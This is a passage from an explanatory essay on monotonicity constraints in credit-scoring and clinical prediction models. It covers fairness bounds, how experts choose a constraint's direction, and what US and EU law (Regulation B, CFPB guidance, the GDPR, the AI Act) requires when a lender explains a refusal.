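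Wang and Gupta prove that monotonicity limits this gap. If a score is never negative and never favours the richer of two otherwise equal applicants, then

average score of richer applicants ≤ C × average score of poorer applicants.

C is the largest ratio, across all sets of features, of the share of richer applicants who have those features to the share of poorer applicants who have them. In the example, the ratio is 80/40 = 2 for many hours and 20/60 = 1/3 for few, so C is 2.

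The first step of the proof is to replace each richer applicant's score with the score a poorer applicant with the same hours would get, which cannot lower the richer group's average. Then, because no kind of applicant is more than C times as common in the richer group as in the poorer one, the richer group's new average is at most C times the poorer group's.

The limit weakens as the model uses more features, because the groups can differ in more ways and C tends to grow. Wang and Gupta saw a similar effect in a model of teachers' funding requests that had to favour poorer schools when all else was equal. They divided the schools into four poverty levels and measured the largest gap by which a richer level's rate of positive predictions exceeded a poorer level's. The constraints cut this gap from 0.70 to 0.02 percentage points with two features, but only from 0.75 to 0.26 with 28. The gaps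 were small even without the constraints, which hardly changed accuracy.

They also prove that replacing a model with the closest monotone one cannot make the average gap between neighbouring groups worse. With more than two groups, though, the gap between a particular pair can grow, so a regulator who cares about group averages still has to measure them.

Changing a model's curve can also affect groups nobody had in mind. When the physician smoothed a sudden rise in pneumonia risk between the ages of 81 and 87, the edit affected more women than men, because women live longer on average.

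### Who should choose the direction

Some constraints express a rule about how to treat people, and data cannot show that the direction of such a constraint is wrong. Wang and Gupta imagine a model that predicts how highly employers will rate a CV. If past employers discriminated against older applicants, the model may learn to penalise long experience. Requiring that more experience never lower the predicted rating would correct this, but it might also lower the measured accuracy because the test data contain the same discrimination.

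Tan takes a similar view of credit scores, and therefore excludes statistics that are not monotone in borrowing, even those that help to predict default, such as the trend in a borrower's balance. Excluding them is a policy choice that can make predictions less accurate, so the people responsible for the lender's policy should make it openly instead of leaving it to whoever trains the model.

Other constraints express a belief about the world, such as that survival falls with cancer stage, and need evidence. For example, Vallon and colleagues asked five clinicians how an increase in each feature would affect a prostate cancer patient's chance of surviving ten years, if nothing else changed. They kept the features for which most clinicians gave the same direction, and discussed these with a senior clinician on the team. This left nine features, including age, tumour stage and the level of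 PSA, a protein measured in the blood. The team also considered searching the published research, but thought a survey would be faster and would cover unwritten clinical knowledge.

They then trained boosted trees on 68,345 patients, and the AUC was 0.77 both with and without the constraints. When they trained on random samples of up to 8,000 patients, the constraints helped with 100 or 200 patients and made no difference with more. Constraints that contradicted the clinicians made the predictions worse.

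As with the wildfire models, equal accuracy does not prove that the constraints were right. In the bladder cancer trial, constraints that contradicted the data on stage did not reduce accuracy either.

Vallon and colleagues also tested whether experts can recognise the better model. For each of 216 patients, one of six clinicians compared two charts of the five features with the largest SHAP values, one from a constrained model and one from an unconstrained model, and picked the better prediction. The odds that they chose the constrained model rose by about a third for each unit of difference between the two models' SHAP values (p = 0.031). This suggests that experts notice a model that contradicts their knowledge when the difference is large. The evidence is thin, because only one clinician judged each patient and the models were trained on only 400 cases.

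Data can help developers choose a constraint's direction, but only if they know how the data arose. In *What's the Price of Monotonicity?*, Koklev leaves a feature unconstrained where the evidence is mixed. This rule is sensible when there is no reason to distrust the records. Because the data and the guidelines disagreed in the bladder cancer study, the rule would probably have left stage unconstrained, and the model would have kept the reversal. But developers who always followed the guidelines could enforce a belief that was true only of an older treatment.

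The best evidence would come from patients whose treatment did not depend on how ill they were. Caruana and colleagues note that it is usually unethical to create such data, since doctors would have to withhold care or assign it at random. Without this evidence, removing the feature's effect, as the physician did with asthma, at least does not hide the uncertainty. Whoever sets a constraint's direction should also record the outcome and treatments it assumes, so that others can reconsider it when practice changes.

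## What the law asks of an explanation

American and European law both require a lender to explain a refusal, but neither requires the lender's model to be monotone or simple enough to read. American law requires the main reasons for the refusal, while European law requires an account of how the lender used the applicant's data.

### Reasons for a refusal in the United States

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act bans discrimination in American lending. Amendments in 1976 also required lenders to give reasons when they refuse credit, close an account, worsen its terms or decline to raise a credit limit. Regulation B, which sets out the details, requires lenders to give specific reasons and indicate the principal ones, so it is not enough to write that the applicant fell short of the passing score.

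The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the agency responsible for Regulation B, says in its official *Comment for 1002.9* that the reasons a lender gives must accurately describe factors it actually scored. The lender must name every principal reason, even one whose link to repayment may puzzle the applicant, such as the age of a car. But it need not describe how or why a factor counted against the applicant, so it may write "length of residence" instead of "too short a period of residence".

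The comments also suggest two ways to find the principal reasons in a scoring system. In both, the lender compares the applicant's points for each factor with an average and picks the factors with the largest shortfalls. The average can come from applicants who only just passed or from all applicants. Suppose a lender approves anyone with at least 100 points, and this applicant has 90:

| Factor | Applicant's points | Average of those who just passed | Average of all applicants |
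|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 30 | 32 | 48 |
| Length of employment | 40 | 37 | 42 |
| Recent credit searches | 20 | 32 | 33 |

With the first average, the main reason is the number of credit searches, which are checks by other lenders on the applicant's file. With the second, it is income. The lender may use either average, or any other method with substantially similar results.

A scorecard like this adds up points for each factor, so a factor's shortfall against all applicants equals the size of its negative SHAP value when all applicants are the comparison group. The traditional method and the modern one therefore pick the same reasons. A neural network or a set of boosted trees doesn't award points for each factor, so its owner usually needs a post-hoc method, and the regulation doesn't prescribe one.

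Neither official method is based on what it would take to get approved. Barocas and colleagues see this as an advantage, because a counterfactual explanation that lists the easiest change may leave out the features that hurt the application most. They add that it is unclear whether lenders use the two methods. They also quote a congressional report saying applicants should learn "where and how their credit status is deficient". Applicants learn where but not how if a reason doesn't specify whether a feature's value was too high or too low.

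### When a true reason misleads

Whether an applicant can safely act on a reason depends on whether the model is monotone in the feature it cites. We can compare two scorecards for the same applicant, who has 70 points for income and employment, and has four recent searches.

| Searches in the past year | Monotone scorecard | Non-monotone scorecard |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40 points, approved | 20 points, refused |
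| 1–2 | 35 points, approved | 40 points, approved |
| 3–5 | 20 points, refused | 15 points, refused |
| 6 or more | 10 points, refused | 30 points, approved |

A lender's data could produce the second pattern if people with no searches often have no credit history, and people with many searches have been comparing mortgages.

Both lenders refuse the applicant and might give the same reason, "too many recent credit searches". The applicant may then stop applying for credit until all four searches drop off the file. The first lender would then approve the loan. The second would refuse it again, although it would have approved the applicant with one, two or six searches.

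Regulation B does not require the second lender to mention any of this. "Number of recent credit searches" accurately names the factor on both scorecards. A problem arises when the lender adds a direction to the reason. The official sample form includes reasons without a direction, such as "length of employment", and reasons with one, such as "income insufficient for amount of credit requested".

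Monotonicity keeps such wording from being false. If an applicant gets fewer points for searches than the comparison group's average, someone in that group must have more points, and on a monotone scorecard that person must have fewer searches. "Too many" is therefore true, at least compared with that person. On the non-monotone scorecard, an applicant with no searches gets only 20 points, so a lender that automatically printed "too many recent credit searches" would be giving a false reason.

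In the United States, the Fair Credit Reporting Act requires a lender that relied on a credit score to disclose up to four key factors that lowered it, and allows a fifth if the number of credit searches is one of them. Under the official comments, this list doesn't replace the lender's own reasons for the refusal, so an applicant may be told about searches in both.

### The CFPB's withdrawn guidance

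In *Adverse action notification requirements in connection with credit decisions* (2022), the CFPB said that lenders may not use a complex algorithm if it prevents them from giving specific and accurate reasons for an adverse action. Lenders could not defend themselves by saying that they did not understand their own model.

The CFPB wrote in a footnote that lenders must be able to check the accuracy of post-hoc explanations, because these only approximate a model, and that this may be impossible with less interpretable models. Rudin makes a similar objection, but the CFPB did not adopt anything like her proposal to forbid black boxes where an interpretable model performs equally well. A lender that could show its SHAP-based reasons were accurate would have complied.

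A second circular, the CFPB's *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2023–03* (2024), concerned lenders that use AI and tick boxes on the sample form. According to Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor's *CFPB calls for increased specificity and accuracy on reasons for credit denials* (2023), a ticked box was enough only if it gave a specific and principal reason, and lenders could not use a vague reason to hide the real one.

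The CFPB's *Withdrawn Guidance* lists both circulars as withdrawn on 12 May 2025. The agency withdrew 67 documents that day, according to the National Consumer Law Center (NCLC 2025), which advises lawyers on how to keep using the withdrawn documents in court. Lenders must still give accurate reasons, because the Act, the regulation and the official comments on which the circulars rested remain. But the CFPB no longer officially holds that a model cannot be used if its owner cannot explain it, and a lender could now argue otherwise.

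The CFPB has since changed Regulation B itself, effective 21 July 2026. The law firm Cooley's summary, *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B*, lists three changes, none of them to the notice of reasons. One removes the "effects test", which concerned policies that harm a protected group even without intent to discriminate. Applicants who suspect discrimination may therefore depend more on the stated reasons.

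Monotonicity would not help much with unfair lending. PYMNTS's *Fed's AI Warning Puts Banks' Credit Denials Under Scrutiny* (2026) reports a Federal Reserve warning that rent and employment records can act as proxies for unfair lending. As with the college's score in the earlier example, a credit score that rises with on-time rent payments can still disadvantage a group with fewer such records.

### Model-risk guidance for American banks

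Bank supervisors also care about models because a bad one can lose the bank money. From 2011, guidance from the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, covered how banks should manage this risk. Tan cites the guidance as a reason to want conceptually sound, explainable models, and calls a monotone link between exposure and score a standard way to meet that expectation. But Tan presents monotonicity in every input as a choice, "not a regulatory mandate". Lenders usually constrain the features on a scorecard, not each month of the underlying history.

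The agencies replaced this guidance on 17 April 2026. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) is meant mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets and excludes generative and agentic AI. It sets no enforceable standards. Supervisors will not criticise a bank for departing from it, but they can still act against violations of law or unsafe practices that result from poor model management.

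The passages on building and validating models do not mention monotonicity. Where a model's theory is hard to assess, they suggest interpretability measures or a comparison with other models, so a bank can use either post-hoc explanations or tests of direction. They also recommend comparing predictions with outcomes to check any expert judgment that a model's design relies on heavily. The direction of a monotonicity constraint is such a judgment, but the comparison would not always reveal a mistake, as the bladder-cancer trial showed.

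The guidance doesn't count fixed rules as models if they have no statistical, economic or financial theory behind them. If a lender adopted the rule "approve if income is at least 60" out of habit, the guidance wouldn't cover that rule, even if it harmed applicants.

The OCC announced the revision in its bulletin *Model Risk Management* (2026) and also rescinded its 1997 examination guidance for credit scoring models, according to FindKnowDo's *Bank Regulators Issue Updated Guidance on Use of Risk Management Models*.

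In November 2026 the advocacy group Better Markets criticised a separate OCC framework on AI for not addressing models that reject creditworthy people without a clear reason, according to NJTODAY.NEWS's *Watchdog says OCC's AI guidance for banks fails to protect loan applicants* (2026). The group also wants a guaranteed explanation for every adverse credit decision made with AI. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act already entitles applicants to reasons, so the dispute is largely about whether supervisors will check those reasons.

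### The GDPR and the 2025 ruling

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied across the European Union since 2018, gives people a right of access to their data. If a company makes a significant decision about someone by automated means alone, Article 15 also entitles that person to "meaningful information about the logic involved". Article 22 generally lets them ask for human intervention and contest the decision.

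Scholars long disagreed about whether companies had to explain individual decisions or only the system in general. Barocas and colleagues report that the Article 29 Working Party, the EU body that then issued official interpretations of data protection law, concluded that companies must at least explain individual decisions.

The EU's Court of Justice went further on 27 February 2025 in *Dun and Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22). A mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract costing about €10 a month after an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet. The Court held that the customer was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to the data to reach that result.

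The explanation must be concise and intelligible, so neither a complex formula nor a description of every step is enough. The Court added that it could be enough to tell people how far different data would have led to a different result. A company that claims trade secrecy must hand the information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the interests and decides how much the person may see.

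This ruling doesn't favour readable models over black boxes. A lender that published a long but transparent scorecard might still fail to explain a decision. The Court's example closely resembles a counterfactual explanation, which also works for black boxes. LIME and similar approximations seem less likely to satisfy the ruling, because the company must explain the principles it actually applied.

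Neither the GDPR nor the ruling mentions monotonicity, but a lender with a monotone model can follow the Court's example more easily. On the monotone scorecard, the lender can describe the whole effect of searches on this applicant's decision with one number, by saying it would have approved the applicant with two or fewer. On the other scorecard, the full answer is "one or two, or at least six". If the lender mentioned only two searches, an applicant who cleared all four would be refused again, like the borrower who waited five years instead of two.

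Here too, lenders do more than the text of the law requires. Koklev writes in *What's the Price of Monotonicity?* that the GDPR, European banking guidelines and national rules together create strong incentives for more interpretable models. Lenders can respond by using monotonicity constraints, but the law does not require them to.

### The AI Act

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, classifies systems that assess people's creditworthiness as high-risk, except those that detect fraud. Article 13 requires providers to make such systems transparent enough for the organisations that use them to interpret the output, which helps the lender rather than the applicant. The Act also mentions interpretation tools in its provisions on human oversight, so it does not rule out post-hoc methods.

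Article 86 of the EU AI Act gives applicants a right to a clear and meaningful explanation of an AI system's role in a decision and of the decision's main elements. The right applies when a decision based on a high-risk system's output significantly harms them. Unlike the GDPR's rule on automated decisions, it also covers decisions in which an employee makes the final choice with the system's help. It applies only where other EU law does not already provide the same right.

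Neither article mentions monotonicity. The "main elements" resemble the American principal reasons, and Article 86 does not explicitly require a lender to state the direction in which an element counted. An applicant who learns that searches were a main element could make the same mistake as an American applicant.

The 2024 text of the EU AI Act set 2 August 2026 as the start date for both the duties on high-risk credit systems and Article 86. It largely exempted systems already in use unless their design later changed significantly. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the high-risk duties, until December 2027 at the latest for uses such as credit scoring, so lenders cannot rely on the dates in the 2024 text. Article 86 is in a different chapter from those duties, so its start date is open to argument.

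The EU's revised Consumer Credit Directive, which member states must apply from 20 November 2026, also gives consumer borrowers a more specific right to request a clear explanation of an automated credit assessment, including its logic and risks. The directive does not require monotone models either.

### Contesting a refusal

A violation of monotonicity can show that a model is wrong somewhere, but not that a particular refusal was wrong. Freiesleben and colleagues identify three stronger grounds for reversing a decision: equally well-supported models disagree about the applicant, the lender had a wrong value for some feature, or the lender ignored further evidence that would have changed the result. They argue that EU law already gives people some rights to this evidence.

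Wrong values are the easiest of these to prove. If two of the four searches belong to somebody with a similar name, correcting the file leaves two, and both lenders would approve the loan. American notices of reasons exist partly so that applicants can spot such mistakes. *What Colorado's amended AI law means for banks* (Crosman, 2026) reports that Colorado will go further from 1 January 2027, when banks will have to show customers all the data an AI system used to refuse a loan and give them a way to correct it. That will help applicants whose files are wrong, whether or not the model is monotone, but those whose files are correct will still need to know which way each feature counts.
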